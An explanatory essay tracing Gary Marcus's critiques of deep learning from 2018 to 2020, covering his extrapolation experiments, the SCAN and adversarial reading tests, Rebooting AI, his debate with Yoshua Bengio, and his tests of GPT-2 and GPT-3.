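# Gary Marcus's case against deep learning before "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2018–2020)

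## The 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" and the experiments behind it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was a professor of psychology at New York University for many years, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks alone will not produce general intelligence. He came to AI from research on how children learn. MIT Technology Review's *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* (2015) profiled him as the founder of a new company, Geometric Intelligence, who took ideas for machine learning from watching his two-year-old son. His best-known attack on deep learning is the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but most of its argument is older. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which he posted on January 2, 2018, is the fullest early version.

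A neural network consists of simple units, called nodes, and the connections between them. Each node holds a number, its activation. Each connection has a weight that multiplies the activation passing along it, and a node computes its own activation from the sum of its weighted inputs. To train a network, a programmer feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly so that the error shrinks. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers of nodes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text.

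Symbol manipulation is the older way of making a machine compute. The programmer writes explicit variables and rules, and the rules hold for any value. For example, a line of code that multiplies an item's price by the number ordered works even for a price nobody has entered before. Marcus thinks that human minds do something like this, and that AI will need a hybrid system that combines neural networks with symbol manipulation.

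### The even-number experiment

The 2018 paper relies on simulations that Marcus ran in 1997. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) gave a small network a very simple task, the identity function f(x) = x, where the output should be the same number as the input. He wrote the numbers in binary and used ten input nodes and ten output nodes, one for each digit, with ten hidden nodes in between. When he trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, it copied even numbers correctly, including some that were not in its training set, but got every odd number wrong in the same way. In Marcus's 2018 example, the network received 15 and output 14. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden nodes, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

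The reason lies in the rule by which backpropagation changes a weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving node × activation of the sending node

Every even number ends in 0 when written in binary. So the last input node has an activation of zero in every training example, the product on the right is zero, and the weights leaving that node keep their random starting values. The error signal at each output node depends only on that node's own target and output, so the network can learn to copy nine digits perfectly without learning to copy the tenth. The last output node has only been trained to produce 0, so it produces 0. Marcus called these two properties input independence and output independence. Extra hidden layers do not remove them, because each output node must still learn its own weights from the layer below.

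None of this is a malfunction, as Marcus acknowledged. A final 1 never appears in the training data, so 14 is a defensible answer to 15. He objected that people do not give that answer. For the digits, his only evidence about people was "informal testing" of adults. He had firmer evidence from a study of seven-month-old infants, which Marcus (2003) describes in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001). The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable strings with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga". They then heard strings made entirely of new syllables, and looked longer towards the ones that broke the pattern.

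The network may have failed where a person would succeed because it had never been trained with its last node switched on, whereas a person already knows what a 1 is. Marcus tested this explanation by training a network to copy all ten digits of both odd and even numbers, then training it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It did not reverse the odd numbers, so its experience with the last digit in the copying task had not helped. He also tried a small network that predicted the next word of a sentence, a distant predecessor of today's language models. After training on "a rose is a rose", "a tulip is a tulip" and similar sentences, it could not complete "a blicket is a", even if its training had included "blicket" in sentences about bees.

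Marcus drew the idea of a training space from these results. Each input is treated as a list of features, such as "the last digit is 1". An input lies inside the training space if all its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value never appeared. Generalizing to inputs inside the space is interpolation, and generalizing to inputs outside it is extrapolation. Marcus claimed that the popular kinds of network could only interpolate.

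Whether a network can extend the identity function depends heavily on how the numbers are encoded. Marcus pointed out that a network that represents a number by the activation of a single node can do it easily if its nodes are linear (the output is simply proportional to the input), because it has only one weight to learn. This exception is narrow, since it does not extend to nonlinear nodes. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks that were trained to copy numbers between −5 and 5 and then tested on numbers between −20 and 20. With every type of nonlinear node, the error rose steeply once the numbers left the trained range. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) used mathematical argument and experiment to show that encoding also matters when applying an identity rule to new items. Networks that give each item its own node cannot do this, while networks that describe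 items by shared features partly can.

### The exception for convolution

By 2018 most image-recognition networks used convolution, which the 1997 networks lacked. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input, so what it learns about a circle in the top left of a picture also applies in the bottom right. Marcus granted that this solves one class of problems similar to his own, but denied that it solves the general problem.

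Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, tested the concession on a five-digit version of the task. A plain one-layer network had almost no error on even numbers but an error of 0.99 on odd ones. A convolutional network and three other modified networks had almost no error on either. One of those three merely swapped the codes for 0 and 1, which the researchers called "a cheap hack".

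The experiment therefore cannot prove that neural networks are unable to copy a digit they have never seen, because they can if somebody builds in the assumption that all the digits should be treated alike. Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless agreed with Marcus on the larger issue. Training examples usually occupy a thin slice of the possible inputs, and fitting that slice smoothly does not determine how a network will behave outside it. In their example from language, if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A standard network recognized 85.9% of the contradictions in a test set, but only 78.1% when the researchers swapped the two sentences. A version with the symmetry built in scored 85.2% on the swapped pairs.

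*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) notes that people find the task easy because the match between input and output positions is so obvious to them. When a network has to turn the pixels of a picture into the name of a digit, there is no single "identity" between input and output to extend. It is therefore fair to object that how far the even-number result applies to a given task depends on whether the task has that kind of structure, which Marcus thinks is very common in language.

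### From one experiment to ten challenges

Marcus first warned the public about this in a *New Yorker* article in November 2012, when deep learning had only just become famous. He called it "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it lacked ways to represent causes, had no obvious means of logical inference, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to", the second of which he had tested in the even-number experiment.

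The 2018 paper expands the list to ten challenges. Marcus traced four of them directly to the failure to extrapolate: deep learning needs enormous amounts of data, transfers badly to new situations, struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states, and is easy to fool. Two more seem to belong with these, though he did not say so explicitly: networks' trouble with hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses, and their dependence on a stable world. Both concern inputs that differ from the training data.

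The other four complaints are that networks are opaque, do not combine well with existing knowledge, do not distinguish causes from correlations, and are hard to engineer with. These are separate from the problem of extrapolation, since a network could extrapolate perfectly and still be opaque. Marcus supported them mostly by citation and illustration, and he conceded that the long-run importance of opacity "remains unclear". On prior knowledge, he gave questions that any adult can answer, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and added that as far as he knew nobody had even tried such questions with deep learning. The lack of attempts could not show how well deep learning would answer them.

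The experimental weight of the paper rests on three studies by other people.

The simplest experiment tested reading comprehension. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a sentence to the paragraph that did not change the answer and would not mislead a human reader. In Marcus's example, a system correctly identified John Elway as the winning quarterback of one Super Bowl, but answered incorrectly after a sentence was added about a fictional quarterback in a fictional "Champ Bowl". Across sixteen published systems, the mean score fell from 75% to 36%. When Jia and Liang allowed ungrammatical strings of words as distractors, the mean for four systems fell to 7%. These results make it hard to believe that the systems had understood the paragraphs.

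Marcus discussed transfer using the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a DeepMind learning method, on the standard game and then changed the game slightly. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points when given only the image, and about 11 when also given labels for the objects on the screen. The researchers' own system, which reasons about objects and causes, averaged 41. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C scored roughly 8 to 10 and the researchers' system roughly 35.

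This evidence has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues worked at Vicarious, the company that had built the rival system, and they reported no score for A3C on the unaltered game, so their figures do not show how far its performance fell. In a separate test, reported in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), A3C scored over 400 points on the original game and never more than 3 on the variants. Further training that started from the old network did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

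The study closest to Marcus's own work is by Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built a miniature language, SCAN, of 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", each with one correct sequence of actions. They then trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and tested them on commands that the networks had not seen:

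| What was new in the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", previously seen only alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", previously seen only alone | 1.2% |

The contrast between the last two rows is the study's most instructive result. The networks had been trained on commands that combine turning left with other actions, such as "walk left", but on jumping only by itself. A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can understand "jump twice" without being taught it. Since "jump" was not an unseen input, the case resembles Marcus's digit-reversal test more than his original one. The networks had been trained on the item but failed to apply a familiar operation to it.

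Lake and Baroni called the high scores an important positive result. They also found that performance rose as they added examples of "jump" in combination, to 38.3% with eight different commands and 88.4% with thirty-two. So the networks did generalize, but they needed many examples and improved gradually, whereas learning a rule would have let them handle every combination at once.

### What Marcus proposed, and what he left out

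In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", Marcus wrote that deep learning should stay as "one tool among many", a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. The Next Web (2018) nevertheless reported that he wanted researchers to abandon it and start over. Marcus bore some of the blame for the confusion. In a September 2017 tweet, which the article reproduces, he had written that "Deep Learning is not enough, and we need to start over".

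Marcus suggested four directions for research. The first was unsupervised learning, which doesn't need labeled examples, and especially the kind children do when they set themselves a problem and solve it. The second was hybrid systems that use neural networks for perception and symbols for abstraction and inference. He also wanted AI researchers to draw on cognitive and developmental psychology, especially on what infants may know from birth about objects, space and time. Lastly, he asked for harder tests, such as having a system watch an arbitrary video and answer open-ended questions about it, or having a robot put up a tent from the instructions.

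Marcus limited the paper to deep learning "as it is primarily used", which in 2018 meant sorting inputs into categories. A footnote excludes other uses, including generating synthetic images and learning probability distributions. A language model learns a probability distribution over what comes next in a text. Much of what made deep learning famous in the following years was therefore outside the paper's scope, although the "rose is a rose" test shows that Marcus thought his argument also applied to predicting words.

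### The quarrel of January 2018

Replies came within days, and Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collected the main ones. Thomas Dietterich, a senior figure in machine learning, posted at least ten tweets. His central objection was that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network builds an internal representation of the source sentence and generates the translation from it, and does so better than any symbolic system had. Dietterich described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still discovering.

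Dietterich also argued, as Mitchell and colleagues recorded, that no method extrapolates. On this view, a system that seems to extend from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones has found a representation in which the two no longer differ, and it is interpolating within that representation. Mitchell and colleagues answered with the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbital period was twice as long as any that Newton had known. If Dietterich is right, the helpful representation still has to come from somewhere, and in the even-number task a person chose it. Marcus's problem then remains as the problem of finding the right representation, but it looks less like a permanent barrier, since a network might learn such representations for itself.

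Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, endorsed Dietterich's criticism. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning (training on labeled examples), and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". The two had held a friendly public debate three months earlier. Marcus later wrote in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that the paper ended their friendship.

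The charge of confusion does not fit the text well. Marcus had written that deep learning and unsupervised learning are "not in logical opposition", and had discussed LeCun's proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a video. He expected such systems to still need large amounts of data and to lack explicit variables. LeCun could fairly have said that a paper that defines its subject as the classification of patterns invites the misunderstanding, and Marcus and his critics continued to argue over what counts as deep learning.

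Marcus answered that same month with an essay, "In Defense of Skepticism about Deep Learning". When the dispute resumed late in the year, he wrote another, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), in which he conceded to Dietterich that nobody had formally proved any limit on deep learning. He said there was strong suggestive evidence of limits: poor reasoning, poor language comprehension, and image classifiers that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. LeCun had said that Marcus hated deep learning. Marcus replied that it was "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems" and that his quarrel was with people who oversold it. His position was more modest than that of the 1998 paper, which had derived a limit from the training equations of particular networks.

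### Later tests of compositional skill

Researchers kept following up the SCAN tests longer than any other evidence in the 2018 paper. Lake, Baroni and a colleague soon decided that the "jump" test had been too opaque and devised an easier one, in which networks must rearrange familiar words, as in "jump around right". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reports that the new test confirmed and strengthened the original conclusion. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the convolutional networks' mistakes followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

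The strongest result in favor of neural networks also came from Lake and Baroni. In 2017 they had proposed "learning to learn" as a possible remedy, which meant exposing a network to many small worlds governed by similar rules and rewarding it for coping with new ones. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that this worked. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) describes the method, in which each training episode has its own miniature grammar for turning strings of invented words into strings of colors. The network, a transformer (the design behind today's language models), receives a few solved examples and a new string, and has to produce the colors for that string. Lake and Baroni claimed that it equaled or exceeded people at systematic generalization on these tasks.

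If the claim holds, it weakens the view that a network needs built-in symbols to combine familiar parts in new ways, because here the skill came from the choice of training tasks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* argues that human-like compositionality is still missing, since the network never has to infer the grammar explicitly. One can also describe the 2023 method in Marcus's 1998 terms. By training on many grammars, Lake and Baroni made the next grammar resemble those the network already knew, which enlarged the training space until the test fell inside it. Marcus had already said in 2018, about adding altered copies of images to a training set, that broadening the training examples can deal with extrapolation, though he expected this to be less useful in language than in vision.

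## The 2019 book "Rebooting AI" and the debate with Yoshua Bengio

In *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, took much the same faults that the 2018 paper had listed and grouped them under one complaint, that current AI could not be trusted. An unreliable system is good enough for a search engine, where users can discard the bad results, but not for a household robot. They saw deep learning as only part of the problem. According to InfoQ's *Book Review Rebooting AI*, they held that trustworthy AI also needs good engineering, human values and regulation.

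As a technical remedy, "Rebooting AI" proposes giving machines cognitive models and commonsense reasoning. A cognitive model is an internal record of which things exist, how they relate and what has happened to them. Commonsense reasoning is drawing the everyday conclusions that a text leaves unstated. The 2018 paper had touched on both, but the book explains in detail why a machine would need them.

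### A story about a lost wallet

Marcus and Davis made their most detailed case in a chapter on reading, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019). It uses a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet and counts the money twice.

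Why did Thompson slap his pocket? Wilder doesn't explain, and no reader needs her to. Thompson believed that he had his wallet, the question made him doubt it, and he felt his pocket to find out. Marcus and Davis listed what a reader has to know to follow this:

- Someone can drop a thing and not notice.
- Many people keep a wallet in a pocket.
- Wallets often contain money, which matters to people because they pay for things with it.
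- People who discover that something important may not be as they assumed often rush to check.
- You can often tell whether something is in a pocket by feeling the outside.

The knowledge also has to be flexible. If Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, Thompson would not have been so alarmed. In the 1970s Roger Schank of Yale tried to give machines this kind of knowledge as "scripts" for standard situations, such as a visit to a restaurant, but understanding stories takes far more kinds of knowledge than scripts contain.

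In November 2018 Marcus and Davis gave the passage to a leading question-answering model on the Allen Institute for AI's website. It correctly said how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. When asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it wrongly said Thompson had found the wallet. Four questions about one story are enough to show that the model was unreliable, but too few to estimate how often it made mistakes.

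Marcus and Davis also tried Talk to Books, which Google had launched in 2018. Google had turned the sentences of 100,000 books into vectors (lists of numbers meant to capture meaning), and the program answered a question by returning the twenty sentences whose vectors were closest to the question's. When they asked "Where did Harry Potter meet Hermione Granger?", none of the twenty sentences came from the first Harry Potter novel or answered the question. Marcus and Davis didn't say whether the novel was among the 100,000 books, which weakens this evidence.

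Their other test avoids that problem. They asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and six of the twenty answers correctly identified Judas. When they changed "30 pieces of silver" to "30 coins", two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. The right answers were certainly in the collection, but the program stopped finding them as the wording changed.

The chapter also describes a failure outside deep learning. WolframAlpha, which relies on large built-in databases, had Ella Fitzgerald's birth and death dates, but when asked whether she was alive in 1960, it interpreted the question as whether she is alive now and answered no. Marcus and Davis admitted that other approaches had not really worked either, because classical AI was better at building cognitive models but poor at learning, and nobody could write down by hand everything that language requires.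 The chapter therefore makes a good case that machines in 2019 could not read, but a weaker one for any particular solution.

### Whether more data would help

Marcus and Davis used Google Translate as their example of what data can do. The Canadian parliament has to publish its proceedings in both English and French, which gives a network a huge supply of matched sentences. They pointed out that no collection of questions and answers is nearly as large. Even if someone built one, it would be a tiny sample of the questions people can ask, and a network gets less reliable the further it goes from its training examples. TechTalks' review of the book quotes them as writing, "In a truly open-ended world, there will never be enough data." This argument applies Marcus's 2018 point about extrapolation to reading.

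They expected companies to keep patching individual failures instead. In August 2018, Google Translate mistranslated "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" into French, using the verb for a machine that functions. By March 2019 it translated the sentence correctly, but the mistake returned if they left off the final period or changed "electrician" to "engineer".

The argument has a gap, because it assumes that a machine learns to answer questions from examples of questions and answers. A language model learns from any text, and text is plentiful. Marcus later gave a better argument, which he took from Doug Lenat, who had spent decades putting common sense into a database called CYC. Writers leave common sense out because their readers already have it, so a machine can't simply collect it from the web. But facts that nobody states still affect what people write.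 Characters in thousands of stories reach into their pockets for their wallets, and a network might learn from them that people keep wallets in pockets, even if no writer states it. Experiments would have to show whether a network could learn such facts reliably.

Nicholas Meverel, who reviewed the book for *The University Bookman*, accepted its criticism of current AI but attacked its remedy. He doubted that people perceive the world through a model made of explicit facts, and referred readers to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had used the same doubt to explain the failures of earlier AI. To pick up a mess, for example, a robot must know what counts as one. That requires knowing what a well-ordered room is, and so what people might want to do in the room, and so on until the robot needs an understanding of human life in general. Many everyday concepts also lack clear boundaries. It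 is unclear, for instance, whether buying someone a martini on their birthday counts as a birthday party.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write common sense down as a list of facts, and the five facts about wallets do look like the start of such a list. Meverel went further and concluded that nobody can engineer intelligence, because algorithms can only tell whether things are identical. That describes a logic program better than a neural network, which works with degrees and can learn to sort tidy rooms from messy ones without a definition of either. If vagueness is the main obstacle, it counts in favor of learning from examples, a conclusion Meverel did not intend.

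### The debate in Montreal

Marcus spent much of 2019 arguing with deep learning researchers on Twitter. The dispute led to a public debate on December 23 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Marcus and Bengio met at Mila, the Montreal institute for machine learning, and Vincent Boucher of the group Montreal.AI moderated. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, the conversation was "remarkably civil".

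Marcus argued for hybrid systems. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) quotes his central claim, that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic". Marcus explained his reasoning in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Nearly all software, he wrote, rests on four ideas: variables, the instances that can fill them, the bindings that tie an instance to a variable, and operations over variables. Together they let a rule such as y = x + 2 apply to any number. They don't tell a computer how to learn the rule, but deep learning is good at learning, so Marcus concluded that AI needs both.

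Marcus could point to hybrid systems that already worked. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves, and Google Search combined them with a large symbolic database of facts.

Bengio agreed that something was missing from deep learning, and had given a lecture on it twelve days earlier. He borrowed the terms "System 1" and "System 2" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) describes System 1 as intuitive, fast and unconscious, and System 2 as deliberate, logical and sequential. Deep learning had mastered System 1 thinking, and Bengio wanted to extend it to System 2. He maintained in the debate that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

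The readings Bengio chose for the audience, listed on the debate's official page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, show how he hoped to do it. One idea was attention, a calculation that weights the items in a network's memory so that the network draws mainly on a few of them. Bengio's paper "The Consciousness Prior" proposed using attention to select a handful of abstract items at a time, about as many as one sentence can express, and having the network reason over those.

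Another idea was modularity. In "Recurrent Independent Mechanisms", Bengio and his colleagues split a network into modules that work mostly on their own. At each step, only the modules most relevant to the input change their state, and they exchange information through attention. The researchers hoped that when one thing in the world changes, most modules can keep working as before.

The last was causal learning. Suppose A causes B, and something then changes how often A occurs. A model that predicts A first and then B from A has to relearn only its first part, while one that predicts B first and then A from B has to relearn both. The correct model should therefore adapt faster, so a network can learn what causes what from how fast each model adapts.

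The two agreed on quite a lot. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they agreed on combining deep learning with other methods and differed over terminology and the history of the methods. Bengio had recently written, in a passage that Marcus quotes, that current methods "seem weak" at handling data unlike the data they were trained on. Marcus had been arguing much the same since 1998. By Marcus's account, Bengio even spoke of networks that could pass variables by name, a standard technique of symbol manipulation in which one part of a program gives another a reference to a variable and not just its current value.

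Bengio and Marcus differed on how much to build in. Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of adding much more. Marcus replied that more than 90% of the human genome is active in the development of the brain, so evolution has had plenty of room to build things in, and a computer with gigabytes of memory has more. The genome figure shows that there is room for innate knowledge, but not what that knowledge is. His better point was that we should choose the starting assumptions that make the rest easiest to learn, rather than treat keeping the built-in part small as a goal in itself.

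Kahneman's remarks partly supported each side. In an early 2020 conversation with Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, quoted in d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), he said that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols". He also said that System 1 "certainly knows language", which is awkward for Marcus, who had made language his main example of what deep learning could not master. At a second Montreal debate in December 2020, Kahneman said that the idea of two systems had perhaps been adopted "more than it should have been".

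### Was it a quarrel about a word?

Marcus and Bengio continued the argument in writing. On December 26 Marcus published a post-mortem subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", in which he took Bengio's new program as a sign that the field had changed course. Bengio replied the same day, and on December 27 he proposed a definition of deep learning broad enough to include his new program. Marcus responded with "A research program is not a set of techniques", and on January 1 he published another post, on terminology.

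Deep learning is very hard to refute if it is defined broadly. The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* reproduces a November 2018 tweet in which LeCun defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions" and said it would be "part of the solution". Gradient-based learning trains a network by making small adjustments to its weights, as in backpropagation. Marcus could have agreed with all of LeCun's statement, and a hybrid system in which a network does the learning would prove LeCun right as well as Marcus.

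The term "symbolic" was no clearer. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who had spent two decades integrating neural networks with symbolic logic, complained that Hinton used "symbolic AI" to mean old expert systems that could not learn, even though symbolic machine learning methods exist. They also described Logic Tensor Networks, in which a programmer writes rules in logic and the training procedure penalizes the network for breaking them. They counted this as a hybrid, although it is deep learning by LeCun's definition.

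One way to find out whether anything real was at stake is to ask what result would have counted against each man. Bengio stated his bet in the exchange after the debate: variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people perform, but "using a substrate very different from GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, the classical symbolic kind). He expected this to avoid the long searches that slow down classical reasoning programs, and to cope better with uncertainty. Marcus bet that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them. Suppose that someone builds a machine that reasons reliably, and that researchers then work out how it does so. The two bets suggest these results:

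| What researchers find inside | Marcus's bet | Bengio's bet |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network with nothing that corresponds to variables and bindings | Loses | Wins |
| A trained network that has developed variables and bindings of its own | Wins | Wins, on a broad definition of deep learning |
| A trained network that depends on symbolic code written by programmers | Wins | Loses |

The first and last rows involve a real disagreement about how to build AI, but the disagreement in the middle row is only about terminology. Marcus acknowledged this when he said such a network would be "a victory not only for neural networks but also for symbol-manipulation". If Bengio was ready to let networks pass variables by name, his own research was heading roughly toward the middle row.

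It can be hard to tell which row a system belongs in. In October 2019 OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. Marcus pointed out that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out the moves, while the neural network only controlled the fingers. Others replied that the robot could have learned to find the moves with further training. The system as built belongs in the last row, but nobody could tell from looking at it whether it needed the conventional program.

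Marcus's bet has a weakness, since he gave no rule for deciding when part of a network "maps onto" a variable, though he acknowledged that the truth might be hard to discern. In the same paper he discussed DeepMind's Atari player, whose internal states correlate to some degree with the state of the game. He denied that such systems have a real internal model, because they transfer so poorly to altered games. If failure counts as evidence that a system has no model, and success as evidence that it has one, nothing could show that AI can do without models. To avoid this, someone has to look inside the network and determine whether it has a model independently of how well it performs.

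D'Avila Garcez and Lamb suggested dropping the "symbols versus neurons" debate and asking how to compute and learn with symbols, inside or outside a neural network, and how efficiently it can be done. This is a better question because experiments can answer it. They also noted that the networks of the time could represent statements about particular things, but not the full range of statements that use "every" and "some".

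### "The Next Decade in AI"

Marcus dated the paper February 14, 2020, and called it in part a reflection on the debate. It was the most constructive thing he had written on the subject. He proposed four steps towards robust AI, meaning AI that can apply what it knows to many problems as dependably as an ordinary adult, without having to be superhuman.

The first is the hybrid architecture he had defended in Montreal. He left open whether a more efficient method would replace deep learning as its learning component.

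The second step is large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. Marcus, Davis and a colleague had worked out an example in 2017, a set of general axioms about containers. One axiom is that objects cannot overlap in space, and another is that a given quantity of liquid can fill any region of a specific volume. None is specific to tea kettles, yet together they should let a machine infer that water in a kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout, even if the kettle has an unfamiliar shape. Marcus expected a system to learn most of its knowledge, starting from a built-in framework for time, space and causality. He knew of no system that could learn such axioms.

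Marcus's best example of reasoning, the third step, was Lenat's CYC. Given the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, it could draw subtle conclusions about what each character knew and intended at each moment. But people had translated the plot into formal logic by hand. CYC had taken thousands of person-years to build, and Marcus conceded that the payoff had "not been compelling".

In the last step, which depends on the other three, a machine has to build cognitive models for itself from text or video. If you hear that someone put two books on an empty shelf and later added another, you update your picture of the shelf to three books. Marcus said that very few people were working on how to make a machine do this with a whole story, and he had no method to offer. The most important step is therefore the least developed part of his plan. He presented the four steps as necessary for robust AI but did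 not claim that they were sufficient.

Marcus wrote that without detailed internal models of the world, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2", the language model OpenAI had released in 2019, getting some things right without understanding them. While he was editing the paper, Google announced Meena, a chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2. In one of its published conversations, Meena gave the same band as its favorite and its least favorite. In another, it wrote that it was learning Cantonese and, a few lines later, that it was a native speaker. Marcus took this as a sign that more data alone would probably not help, and wrote that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

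## The 2020 tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what happened when they were repeated

Marcus tested GPT-2 by typing the beginnings of sentences into it and reading how it finished them. He published the results in The Gradient in January 2020, as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. In August he and Davis published similar tests of its successor, GPT-3. They printed their prompts word for word, so other people could try them on newer models, and several did.

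### GPT-2 and the blank slate

Marcus began with an old dispute about how much of the mind is innate. Nativists, among them Kant, Noam Chomsky and Marcus himself, think learning needs a built-in starting point, such as a grammar or a grasp of objects, space and time. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke think experience supplies nearly everything. Marcus saw that GPT-2 could serve as an experiment on this question. It was a network with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. OpenAI had not built in parts of speech, sentence structure or the concept of an object. Although somebody had designed the network, Marcus thought it came "awfully close" to a blank slate.

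Marcus gave GPT-2 a good deal of credit for writing fluent sentences, staying on topic and coping well with typing errors. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", although nobody had given it a table of cities and languages.

GPT-2 did much worse with places that people write about less. It continued the same sentence with "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg, and of five such places it got only Figueres, in Spain, right. It also failed at simple counting. When Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus had posted similar failures on Twitter in October 2019, and LeCun had blamed them on the network's lack of training with numbers. Marcus replied with failures that involved no numbers, such as losing track of where somebody had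 left an object.

GPT-2 also scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented at a conference in December 2019. He didn't say in the essay how many questions the benchmark had or how well people did on them, so the individual failures are more informative than the score.

Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and that so far it had failed. The result shows only that one network of one size did not learn to count trophies from 40 gigabytes of text. It can't show what a larger network would learn from more text. Locke was also writing about sensory experience, which GPT-2 never had. Marcus dismissed this objection in a footnote because people can understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without any pictures, but those people have already seen babies and shoes.

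### Does predicting words amount to understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told *The New Yorker* that if a machine could "perfectly predict the next word", that would be "the equivalent of understanding". Marcus called this fundamentally misguided. People do predict words, and they read "blue" faster after "the sky is", but they also understand words they didn't expect. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but still understood him. For Marcus, understanding a sentence means interpreting it. A reader of the trophy sentence has to work out what happened on the table, not just predict that a number comes next.

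The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting perfectly. It doesn't refute Sutskever's claim, which was the converse, that nothing could predict perfectly without understanding. The trophy example supports his claim, since the only dependable way to predict the number in every sentence of that form anyone might write is to do the sum. The writer Gwern called this line of thought "logically impeccable", in a passage quoted in *larger language models may disappoint you*, because a model could hardly guess its way through every possible trick question.

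The weakness of Sutskever's claim is that it assumes a network predicts "perfectly", so it doesn't show how close to perfect a network of affordable size will come. Most text contains no sums, so a network can become very good at predicting text while still getting sums wrong, as GPT-2 evidently did. Whether a larger network would get them right had to be tested, and GPT-3, 116 times larger by Gwern's figure in *GPT-3*, arrived within months.

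### "GPT-3, Bloviator"

Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 in 2020 and didn't get it, so a colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. They published the results in MIT Technology Review on August 22, 2020, as *GPT-3, Bloviator*, with a link to the complete list of tests. According to Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), OpenAI's Greg Brockman had promised them an invitation with "special priority" but didn't send one, and they had to wait until OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021.

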